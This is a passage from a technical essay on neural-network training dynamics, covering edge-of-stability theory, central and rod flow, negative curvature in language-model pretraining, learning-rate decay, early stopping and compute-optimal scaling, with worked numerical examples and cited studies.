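On average, the weights move as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness that increases with the size of the swings. When sharpness is above the limit, the swings grow until they push it back below, and then they die away. Because the push depends on x², it is negligible at first and then becomes strong within a few steps, which is why sharpness drops so abruptly.

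Self-stabilization works only if the run does not diverge first. Ahn and colleagues argue that networks avoid divergence because their loss flattens out away from the minimum, whereas a parabola keeps getting steeper. They trained three networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 2/30. The two with the usual nonlinear activation functions converged, while the third, which was purely linear, diverged.

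### The averaged path

Nobody can easily predict individual swings, which are often chaotic when several directions are unstable. Cohen and colleagues predict the average position instead. Under the average gradient above, the sharpness changes per step by about

−η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖².

The first term is progressive sharpening, and it is positive when going downhill on the loss leads to higher curvature. The second is the reduction due to the swings. The sharpness stays at 2/η only if the two cancel, which requires

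σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Putting this value back into the average gradient removes the part of ∇L that lies along ∇S. The averaged path then follows the steepest direction down the loss that does not change the sharpness. If going downhill would lower the sharpness, the swings die out and the path is ordinary gradient flow again. The averaged path, which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow, is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where S is at most 2/η.

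A loss with three weights shows the balance exactly:

L(x, y, z) = ½yx² − 0.02y − 0.04z.

Again, y is the curvature across the valley. The second term decreases as y grows, so progressive sharpening is built in, and z stands for everything that can improve without affecting the sharpness. The loss has no minimum, so it models only one stretch of training. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the sharpness is y, its gradient is (0, 1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (0, −0.02, −0.04). The formula gives σ² = 0.04, so the swings are ±0.2.

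Suppose η = 0.1, so the limit is 20, and a run starts at x = 0.2 and y = 20. The slope in x is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the next x is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the one after that is 0.2 again. The slope in y is ½ × 0.04 − 0.02 = 0, so y stays at 20. At every step, the weight z increases by 0.004 and the loss falls by 0.00016. Gradient flow along the valley floor would lower the loss by 0.0002 in the same time, since it could also increase y. The swings therefore slow progress by a fifth. They also keep the loss 0.4 higher than on the valley floor. In general, this extra loss averages ½Sσ², which equals σ²/η because S = 2/η.

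Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six kinds of network, including image classifiers and models that learned to sort sequences. They started gradient descent and the central flow from the same weights and measured the distance between the two paths. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved far away once the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings and the smoothed loss curve.

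This is strong evidence for small networks trained on full batches, but the derivation is not rigorous, and the central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises. At very high rates, a real run can blow up in the middle of training, which never happens under the central flow. Very large spikes and activation functions with kinks also make the approximation worse, and it is often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. Computing the central flow requires the top eigenvectors and some third derivatives at each step, so nobody can run it on a large model.

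The central flow also takes for granted that the sharpness stays at 2/η, since its formula for σ² comes from imposing that condition. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, replaced the assumption with three linked equations, for the center of the swings, their direction and their size. The equation for the size a says that

da/dt = (S − 2/η)a,

with time measured so that one training step takes η. The swings grow when the sharpness is too high and shrink when it is too low. Combined with the push toward lower curvature, this is enough to bring the sharpness to the limit. The model also reproduces the overshoot when a run first crosses the limit, which the central flow smooths away.

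The equation for a also explains why the average should be 2/η. Dividing both sides by a shows that the logarithm of the swing size changes at the rate S − 2/η. If the swings are the same size at the start and end of a cycle, these changes add up to zero, so the sharpness must average 2/η over the cycle.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, use an average of this kind to connect the models. They distinguish three time scales. The swing changes sign at every step, its size grows and shrinks over a slower cycle, and the center drifts more slowly still. In the three-weight example, a small disturbance makes y and the size of the swings cycle with a period of about 300 steps, while z drifts throughout. Their own model, rod flow, averages out only the sign changes. Averaging it over the cycles as well gives the central flow.

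They compared these models with gradient descent on three small networks. All the models kept the sharpness at or around the limit and followed the real run more than ten times as closely as gradient flow did. In a longer run, the error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and about doubled when a third did. Nobody has yet proved how closely the central flow or rod flow tracks a real run.

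### How the learning rate selects a minimum

The earlier two-weight loss, ½(xy − 1)², shows how a limit on sharpness changes where a run ends. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so from (2, 0) it ends on the curve of minima near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness x² + y² is about 4.47. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle there. It takes this route instead:

| Step | x | y | Output xy | Loss | x² − y² |
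|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.008 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 1.68 |
| Limit | 1.47 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 | 1.68 |

The run ends at a minimum with sharpness of about 2.6. It moved along the curve because each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². Any error in the output therefore moves the weights toward the flatter part of the curve, and large errors with large steps move them most. With η = 0.1, the same loss and starting point lead to a sharpness of about 4.42, close to the value for gradient flow. Both networks end with an output of 1, but they reach different minima because their learning rates differ.

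This run does not show the sustained regime. Its sharpness starts above the limit, three large steps carry it to a flatter part of the curve, and it then converges with its sharpness far below the limit of 4. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that shallow models like this one commonly finish well below the limit, whereas deeper networks finish just under it. They reproduced the behaviour of deep networks with four weights in a row, which in the symmetric case gives the loss ¼(x²y² − 1)². From a single starting point, learning rates of 2/8, 2/10 and 2/12 led to minima with sharpness close to the respective limits of 8, 10 and 12. They also proved that, for small η and starting points in a certain region, the final sharpness is less than 2/η by at most 20η/3.

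In their example, the weights reach a minimum after passing through the edge of stability. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* proves a similar result for more general losses with a continuous set of minima. The result applies to runs that start close enough to a minimum whose sharpness is exactly 2/η, under certain conditions on the loss's third and fourth derivatives. Such a run bounces across the set of minima while drifting along it toward lower sharpness, and then converges. So a run that oscillates can still converge, and in these cases the oscillation determines which minimum it reaches.

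### Adam and minibatches

Most large models train with momentum, an adaptive optimizer and minibatches, and each of these changes the limit. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones, in which each gradient counts β times as much as the one after it. When the weights swing back and forth across the valley, the gradients alternate in sign and mostly cancel, so the average is only (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the size of a single gradient. For the common value β = 0.9, this makes the steps across the valley 19 times smaller and raises the limit from 2/η to 38/η.

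Adam also divides the step for each weight by √ν, where ν is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. For a single weight, this has the same effect as dividing the curvature by √ν. With many weights, the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each entry is divided by the fourth roots of the ν values for its two weights (ignoring a small constant that Adam adds). In full-batch runs by Regis and Chewi with β = 0.9, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η in all three networks and then stayed within a few percent of it.

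Adam can get back below the limit if the weights move to where the curvature is lower, or if the gradients grow, which lowers the preconditioned curvature even when the loss surface stays the same. For example, a weight with curvature 100 and gradients of about 0.01 has a preconditioned curvature of 10,000, which falls to 5,000 if oscillations double the gradients. Cohen and colleagues show that both effects occur with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The ordinary sharpness of a checkpoint trained with Adam therefore isn't enough to tell whether the run was at its limit.

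With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss depends heavily on the training settings and is lower with larger steps and smaller batches, according to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. It does not level off at 2/η or any other fixed value. An example with two data points shows why small batches matter. Suppose one has the loss 10x² and the other has zero loss, so their curvatures are 20 and 0, and the full loss, their average, has curvature 10. Full-batch gradient descent is stable if η is below 2/10 = 0.2. If each step uses one data point at random, about half the steps do nothing and the other half multiply x by 1 − 20η, so x shrinks only if η is below 0.1. At η = 0.1, the sharpness of the full loss is only half of 2/η, which is 20.

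What counts for a minibatch step is the curvature of the minibatch's own loss along its own gradient. If g is the minibatch gradient and H the minibatch Hessian, the step changes the minibatch loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. Averaged over minibatches, the two terms cancel when

average of gᵀHg / average of ‖g‖² = 2/η.

The left-hand side is the batch sharpness, a measure from Andreyev and Beneventano's (2024) work on what they call the edge of stochastic stability. In their account, it has the same role that ordinary sharpness has in full-batch training. In the example with two data points, the second point has no gradient, so it drops out of both averages. The batch sharpness is therefore 20, which gives the correct limit of η = 0.1.

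No one has yet extended the central flow or rod flow to minibatches. Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether a minibatch run oscillates around any smooth path, though they note that random sampling strengthens the push toward lower curvature. The precise results for full-batch training therefore don't carry over directly to language models, where we can tell how close a run is to its stability limit only by measuring it directly.

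### What the final sharpness can explain

Researchers understand why the sharpness stops rising at the limit much better than why it rises at all. The 2021 paper did not explain progressive sharpening, and Cohen and colleagues assume it. In June 2026, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* still listed the mechanism as unresolved. Some simplified models do show sharpening, but no general theory derives it from the structure of a network and its data.

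Even so, the known part of the mechanism is a problem for explanations by location. Suppose a full-batch run with η = 0.01 finishes at the edge of stability with a sharpness of about 200. The loss accounts for the tendency to sharpen, which brought the run up to the limit, but the learning rate sets the limit at 200. Continuing the run with a smaller learning rate would raise the sharpness. The loss alone therefore can't explain why the network has this sharpness.

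Sharpness also cannot explain why one network does better on new data than another if both trained with the same learning rate and finished at the stability limit, because their sharpness is nearly the same. An advocate of the flat-minimum explanation could answer that a larger learning rate lowers sharpness and so improves performance. That may be true, but it explains performance by the training process, with sharpness as an intermediate step.

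Explanations by value fare better, because the loss still falls along the averaged path. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow, although it falls no faster than the slope at each point would otherwise allow. The rises in the training curve come from the swings, which add σ²/η to the average loss and largely cancel in the long run. In their experiments, the network's outputs on the averaged path were also close to the time average of its real outputs. If low loss requires a certain output, a network at the edge of stability can be expected to move toward that output, just as Fisher's populations move toward equal spending on sons and daughters.

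But a path on which the loss never rises may not lead to a minimum. If we remove the term for z from the three-weight example, x keeps alternating between 0.2 and −0.2, y stays at 20, and the averaged path has stopped. The loss still slopes downward in the y direction there, and only the limit on sharpness prevents further progress. The path has reached the lowest loss available at this learning rate, which is an optimum only if we count the limit as part of the objective.

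The limit can also affect what a network computes. When Cohen and colleagues compared the outputs of their networks, gradient descent and gradient flow passed through different functions during training, despite starting from the same weights and following the same loss. Where the training data determine the best output, as in the "rain" example, both methods should reach it. Where the data don't determine the output, it can depend on the path training took, and therefore on the learning rate.

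## Whether language models end pretraining at a minimum

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Direct measurements of curvature during training used to come mostly from image classifiers, but in 2026 two groups measured curvature at many points during language-model pretraining. Both found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian, but they disagree about how large these are and whether small-batch runs also operate at a stability limit.

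A single negative eigenvalue is enough to show that a checkpoint is not at a minimum. Moving a small distance s along an eigenvector with curvature −c changes the loss by about

as − ½cs²,

where a is the slope in that direction. At a stationary point a is zero, so the loss falls whichever way you move. Anywhere else, you can choose the direction in which the slope also lowers the loss. Either way, there are better settings as close to the checkpoint as you like.

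### Negative curvature at thousands of checkpoints

Cai and colleagues pretrained models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights, mostly on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They used AdamW, usually with a learning rate that rose over the first 4% of steps, stayed constant, and fell over the last 20%. They collected over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs.

The most negative eigenvalue is difficult to measure because a minibatch exaggerates it. Suppose one minibatch has curvatures of 3 and −1 in two directions, and another has −1 and 3. Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average has a curvature of 1 in both directions. When Cai and colleagues compared ten minibatches at one checkpoint, the directions of most positive curvature nearly coincided, while those of most negative curvature were almost at right angles. This suggests that the most negative curvature measured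 on a single minibatch is mostly noise.

To get around this, they took a vector and repeatedly applied a small step to it, similar to gradient descent, using the Hessian of a new minibatch each time. This shrinks the parts of the vector that lie along directions of positive curvature and grows the parts along directions of negative curvature. They then added a constant to all the curvatures and searched for the smallest constant that stopped the growth, which gives the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Their proof that this works assumes a negative eigenvalue exists, so it does not rule out false positives. But the second group also found negative eigenvalues with a different method, so false positives are unlikely to explain the result.

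The curvature here is preconditioned, as in the last section's account of Adam. Preconditioning can change the size of negative eigenvalues but not their number, so the plain Hessian must have negative eigenvalues too.

Cai and colleagues report negative curvature throughout pretraining. After the warm-up, its size was usually at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature, a condition they call the edge of convexity. In a test of the three larger models at eight peak learning rates, 11 of the 90 checkpoints at the three lowest rates did not meet this condition.

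If the loss were exactly quadratic, even slight negative curvature would eventually make training diverge. With a curvature of −100 and a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent increases the displacement by 10% per step, or about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. A lower learning rate only delays this. The real runs did not diverge, so the loss can't keep bending downward in these directions as a quadratic would. There may be a minimum close by, as at (2, 0.52) in the two-weight example.

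To test for the edge of stability separately, Cai and colleagues added just enough curvature in every direction to cancel the negative curvature. They trained on the resulting quadratic for 25 or 50 steps at various multiples of the real learning rate. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest multiple that made the weights diverge was between 0.9 and 1.1. At the three lowest peak learning rates, 54 of the 90 checkpoints qualified.

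A large enough cut in the learning rate moved runs away from the edge of stability. In one run of the 43-million-weight model, the rate was cut to 0.3 times its previous value, and at 35 of the 41 later checkpoints none of the tested multiples of the rate caused a blow-up. After smaller cuts from a high rate, runs often returned to the edge. Gradual decay also weakened the negative curvature, from about 850 to between 56 and 540 once the learning rate was below half its peak. Relative to the largest positive curvature, it fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less. A model whose learning rate has decayed is therefore often below its stability limit, but it still has negative curvature and so is not at a minimum.

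The edge also disappeared at small batch sizes. The 43-million-weight model was at the edge only early in training with 256 sequences per batch, but for most of the run with 512 or 1,024. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared correlated strongly with the largest batch size that still gave a nearly optimal final loss.

### A quadratic that predicts training

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how long a local quadratic approximation can replace the real loss. They trained a model with 150 million non-embedding weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained on a quadratic approximation for another 10% of the budget, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, then evaluated the resulting weights on the real loss.

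The table gives the share of the training budget for which the quadratic predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%. This share can be at most 10%.

| Batch size | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

The learning rate in these runs fell gradually to a tenth of its peak. When it stayed constant, the quadratics were much less accurate. The good predictions near the end may therefore be due as much to the small steps as to the shape of the loss there.

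Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian, so their quadratics did not blow up, as those of Cai and colleagues would have without the added curvature. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, and a second matrix, R. G is the Hessian the loss would have if the network's output were a linear function of the weights near the checkpoint. It has no negative eigenvalues, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the output scores. R contains the curvature of the network, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output.

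In the two-weight example, where the output is xy, G has y² and x² on its diagonal and xy off it. R has zeros on its diagonal and xy − 1 off it. At (2, 0.52), the smaller eigenvalue of G is zero, and adding R lowers it to −0.02. The negative curvature comes entirely from R, which vanishes when the output reaches its target of 1.

The Gauss-Newton quadratic leaves out negative curvature and still predicts most of the remaining decrease in loss. This suggests that negative curvature matters little for the loss late in training, but does not show that it is absent.

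*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that a small model reached a minimum with positive curvature. A simpler case can be worked out on paper with a toy language from *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each sentence consists of a city and the name of someone who lives there, and the model stores a separate score for every pair of city and name. The output scores are the weights themselves, so R is zero and there is no negative curvature anywhere. If every name occurs in every city, finite weights minimize the loss. Negative curvature in cross-entropy training therefore requires a network whose output depends nonlinearly on its weights.

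### The disputed size of the negative curvature

Meterez and colleagues also measured the full preconditioned Hessian, averaging over 10 million tokens, and their results conflict with the one-tenth figure. At batch size 64, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and at batch size 1,024 they were considerably larger.

The corresponding directions were almost entirely in the layers that feed the internal units, or neurons, of each block. Meterez and colleagues suspect that these neurons are nearly dead, meaning they almost never activate. Such a neuron has gradients close to zero, so Adam's divisor for its weights is tiny. If the plain curvature is −0.0001 and the divisor is 0.000001, the preconditioned curvature is −100. An eigenvalue like this reflects Adam's rescaling more than the shape of the loss.

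Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Cai and colleagues removed about 6% of the sequences from their measurement data, mostly because rare tokens inflate preconditioned curvature in a similar way. They also started their search from the optimizer's momentum, its running average of gradients, which has almost no component along the weights of a dead neuron, so a search of at most 100 steps could miss such a direction. The presence of negative curvature is much better established than its size. Running both methods on the same checkpoint would test whether these differences in method explain part of the conflict.

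### Two limits on stability

The disagreement about small batches arises because training can become unstable in two ways. The steps can be too large for the average curvature (the 2/η limit), or the curvature can vary too much from one minibatch to the next.

The last section's example with two data points shows both. Their curvatures are 20 and 0, so the average is 10. If each step averages B random draws from the two points, the mean square of x shrinks only if

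η < 0.2 × B/(B + 1).

The limit on the learning rate η is 0.1 for a batch of one, 0.16 for a batch of four, and almost 0.2 for very large batches. A run with η = 0.15 and B = 4 is stable, but cutting the batch size to two makes it unstable.

Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues multiplied both the learning rate and the batch size by factors between ¼ and 4, and trained on the local quadratic with ten random orderings of the data. At batch sizes 1 and 64, stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which indicates that noise sets the limit. They call this small-batch regime a stochastic edge of stability. At batch size 1,024, stability depended on the learning rate alone. Halving the learning rate always made training on the quadratic stable, so no run's learning rate was more than twice its stable limit.

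Meterez and colleagues also argue that the tests by Cai and colleagues were too short to detect this regime. At batch size 64, with 1,024 tokens per sequence, 50 steps cover about 3 million tokens. Meterez and colleagues ran their own tests for up to 300 million tokens, or about 4,600 steps. A disturbance that grows by 1% per step is only 1.6 times larger after 50 steps, but more than 10¹⁹ times larger after 4,600.

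This objection is sound, but the longer test also has a weakness. Halfway through training, the quadratic predicts the real loss for at most 2% of the budget. If training on the quadratic diverges after 8%, we may learn little about the real run, whose curvature has changed by then. The longer test is more informative near the end of training, when the quadratic stays accurate for longer. The two groups agree that runs leave the edge of stability as the learning rate decays.

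### What learning-rate decay does

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining usually makes the loss drop sharply. Wen and colleagues propose that this can happen without the weights reaching a minimum. They describe the loss as shaped like a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Large steps make the weights bounce between the walls while they move along the floor. When the steps become smaller, the weights drop toward the floor and the loss falls, but it could fall further if the weights continued downhill along the floor.

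They define the river as a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. They also assume that the gradient near the river never falls below some fixed positive size, so that region contains no stationary point and therefore no minimum.

A loss with two weights shows how this works:

L(x, z) = 50x² − 0.1z.

Here x is the position across the valley, where the curvature is 100, and z is the position along the floor. Suppose minibatch sampling adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the slope in x. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights are on average high enough up the walls to add 0.5 to the loss, while movement along the floor lowers the loss by 0.0001 per step. With a learning rate of 0.001, the walls add only 0.03, but progress along the floor is ten times slower. After 10,000 steps from (0, 0), the average results are:

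| Learning rate | Loss on the floor | Added by the walls | Total loss | Slope of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 throughout | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 for 9,000 steps, then 0.001 | −0.91 | 0.03 | −0.88 | 0.1 |

The third run has the lowest loss, and nearly half a point of its improvement came soon after the learning rate was cut. But the run is no closer to a minimum along the floor than it was just before the cut, because this loss has no minimum.

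Wen and colleagues proved more generally that the expected loss is approximately the loss on the valley floor plus a term proportional to the learning rate. Their proof requires small steps, a straight river, and noise only across the valley.

They also looked for the valley in a real model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They took checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens and computed the loss along the straight line between them. When the learning rate had been constant, the loss was lower between the checkpoints than at either end, as you would expect from two points on opposite walls of the valley. When the learning rate had decayed over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. Both results fit the valley picture well, though each test covers only one line through a space with 124 million dimensions.

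Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, decaying the learning rate to produce checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. They continued training from one decayed checkpoint to the next by raising the rate again. The results were comparable to those of separate runs tuned for each budget, so further training was evidently still useful after decay.

Wen and colleagues trace the valley to differences in how predictable tokens are. In their toy language, the Hessian's eigenvalues for one city sum to 1 − Σp² at the minimum, where p runs over the probabilities of the names. The sum is 0.5 for a city with two equally common names, and about 0.02 if one name has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Unpredictable words therefore form the valley's steep walls and predictable ones its floor. The toy model mainly learned the predictable words during the constant phase,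 and decay improved its probabilities for the unpredictable ones.

If large models behave the same way, explanation by value works better for some outputs than for others. In the earlier "rain" example, where the best output is 0.3, the output fluctuates around 0.3 while the learning rate is high and settles closer to it as the learning rate decays. If "rain" always follows the phrase, the output is still rising slowly toward 1 when training ends.

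### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can also remove much of the bouncing. If one checkpoint is on the left wall and another on the right, their average is near the floor. In the valley example with a learning rate of 0.01, averaging the weights from the last 100 steps reduces the loss added by the walls from 0.5 to 0.005. The average is about 50 steps behind the latest weights along the floor, which adds another 0.005 to the loss.

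Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging helped most while learning rates were high. They also cite a 2024 result by Defazio and colleagues that a constant learning rate with suitable averaging can outperform the usual decay. Training may never have reached the averaged weights. Their low loss shows that the checkpoints were scattered around a better region, but not that this region contains a minimum.

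Averaging the weights does not have all the effects of decaying the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues averaged the weights over the last 4% of tokens in all their runs, but the quadratics still gave poor predictions for the runs with a constant learning rate. They suspect this is because those runs never left the edge of stability.

### Fine-tuning without decay

The checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss isn't always the best one to build on. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under several learning-rate schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on example instructions and answers, trying a wide range of learning rates.

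Before fine-tuning, the models trained without learning-rate decay had a higher loss than the best models with decay, by 0.071 at 1 billion weights and 0.127 at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored higher on average across three benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The larger model's gain is more convincing than the smaller model's, which is slight given that the models with decay differed from each other by up to 0.9 points. When Yano and colleagues added an intermediate training stage on selected data, keeping the learning rate constant throughout again gave the best scores after fine-tuning, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

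Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to flatter minima. Their measurements of lower sharpness are consistent with Meterez and colleagues' finding that curvature grew as the learning rate decayed. The word "minima" is harder to justify, because in the river-valley picture a model trained at a constant rate is still bouncing between the valley walls when training stops, farther from the bottom than a model trained with decay. If flatness explains the better fine-tuning, it is the flatness of the region the weights were moving through.

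### How far from a minimum the final checkpoint is

How close a language model ends pretraining to a minimum depends on whether we measure the distance in loss or in weights. In a direction where the loss has slope g and positive curvature λ, the minimum of a local quadratic approximation is g/λ away, and reaching it would lower the loss by g²/(2λ). If two directions have the same possible reduction in loss but one has a millionth of the curvature, its minimum is a thousand times farther away.

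Meterez and colleagues estimated how the possible improvement at their final checkpoints is spread over directions in parameter space. They numbered the directions from steepest to flattest, using the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix. In the part of the tail they could measure, the improvement available in direction i fell only as i^(−β), with β between 0.1 and 0.2. If β = 0.15 held for the first ten million directions, the steepest 100,000 would account for only about 2% of the possible improvement.

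After the learning rate decays, a language model is probably close to the minimum in its steepest directions. Most of the further reduction possible in the loss is spread over a vast number of flatter directions. Each would reduce the loss very little, but the minimum along it may be far away. These estimates describe the minimum of a quadratic that predicts at most about a tenth of a training run, and the real loss may have no minimum where the quadratic does. In directions with negative curvature, even the full local quadratic has no minimum, so it gives no distance to one.

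The checkpoint's position along the flat directions is still changing. An explanation by value can still hold if the output in question depends mainly on the steep directions. An explanation by location is harder to defend, because it would have to specify which minimum the checkpoint is near while the checkpoint is still moving.

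## Early stopping and limited training budgets

People usually stop pretraining a language model while the loss could still fall along many flat directions. They stop either because the loss on held-out data has started to rise or because the computing budget has run out.

*A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026) reports rising held-out loss in a small language model in the style of Meta's Llama. The average held-out loss fell from 8.36 to 2.80 over the first 4 million tokens, then climbed to 3.90 by 20 million. Early stopping based on this loss would have ended training after about a fifth of the run.

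Large pretraining runs rarely give this signal. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that if each piece of text appears only once, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. The two losses therefore fall together, and the run ends when the training budget is used up.

### Early stopping in least squares

In least-squares regression, the output is a linear function of the weights and the loss is the squared error. The Hessian is then the same everywhere, and each of its eigenvectors gives a separate problem with one weight w and the loss

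½s(w − w\*)²,

where s is the curvature and w\* is the best value for the training data. The slope is s(w − w\*), so with very small steps the distance to w\* shrinks exponentially at rate s. If w starts at zero, then after time t

w(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) w\*.

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 give t = 10.

Ridge regression has a similar effect without stopping early. It adds a penalty ½cw² to the loss and goes all the way to the minimum of the sum. There the slope s(w − w\*) + cw is zero, which gives w = w\* × s/(s + c). With c = 1/t and t = 10, the two methods compare as follows:

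| Curvature s | Fraction of w\* reached by stopping at t = 10 | Fraction reached by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Both methods nearly finish the steep directions and barely begin the flat ones. This helps when the data are noisy, because noise shifts w\* most in the flat directions. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the expected squared error of the stopped weight as

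w₀² e^(−2st) + v(1 − e^(−st))²/s,

where w₀ is the true weight and v is the noise variance divided by the number of examples. The first term is the error from stopping too soon, and the second is the error from fitting noise.

Suppose w₀ = 0.5 and v = 0.01. In a direction with s = 1, the error is about 0.01 whether training stops at t = 10 or continues forever. In a flat direction with s = 0.01, training forever gives an error of 1, while leaving the weight at zero gives 0.25. Stopping at t = 10 gives 0.21, and the best stopping time, about t = 22, gives 0.20. Held-out loss starts to rise when the harm from fitting noise in the flat directions outweighs the improvement training is still making in other directions.

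### How closely stopping matches ridge regression

Ali and colleagues proved that, with c = 1/t, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for every stopping time and any set of input features. If each method uses its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 on average over true weights that point in random directions. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the two methods' lowest errors differed by 0.4%.

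The match is approximate because no single penalty reproduces early stopping in every direction. The penalty that would do so in a direction with curvature s is

c = s/(e^(st) − 1).

Ali and colleagues show that the stopped weights exactly minimize the loss plus a penalty whose strength varies with direction. At t = 10, the strength is 0.095 for s = 0.01 but only 0.000045 for s = 1. A stopped least-squares run can therefore be explained by an optimum, but the objective depends on the stopping time, and the explanation assumes that the weights started at zero.

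The matching penalty also depends on the optimizer. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, matched gradient descent with momentum to ridge regression with penalty c = 2/t². The agreement was closer than without momentum. The error was at most 1.54 times that of ridge regression, and when both methods had their best settings, the average error was at most 1.035 times that of ridge regression.

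Early stopping can also do much better than ridge regression, the penalty it resembles. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that when the target is a linear function plus noise, the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent is never more than a constant multiple of ridge regression's, whereas ridge regression can be worse by a factor that grows with the size of the dataset. One possible reason is that ridge regression can leave more of the distance to w\* uncovered. In the table, it leaves 9% at s = 1, compared with 0.005% for early stopping.

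*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) concludes that the best penalty can be nearly as accurate as statistically possible in cases where the best stopping time cannot. This is compatible with the earlier bound, because early stopping can be somewhat less accurate than the penalty and still have an error within a constant multiple of the penalty's.

The connection is looser outside linear models. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for all smooth convex losses, the two methods' weights are within 45° of each other and differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4. That is a wide margin if you want to know what a model computes. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) relates stopped training to explicit penalties in a wider range of problems, with bounds it describes as somewhat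 coarse.

A neural network's loss isn't convex, and the formula 1 − e^(−st) can hold only while a single quadratic describes the loss. Halfway through the runs of Meterez and colleagues, that period was less than 2% of the training budget. Networks also start from random weights, so a direction that training has barely changed stays near its random starting value, whereas a ridge penalty would pull it to zero.

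### Stopping at the compute optimum

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should train a very large model and stop well before convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed about stopping before convergence but thought that developers were stopping much too soon. They trained over 400 models and described the final loss by

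L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the usual word for weights in this literature) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the training term, B/D^β, to the fact that the model has not trained to convergence. Only unlimited training on fresh text would bring it to zero.

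Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to train on 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α percent, and the lost tokens raise the training term by β percent. At the best allocation these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, and so B/D^β = (α/β) × A/N^α.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Since α/β is 0.95, the loss that more training would remove at the compute optimum is about as large as the loss due to limited model size.

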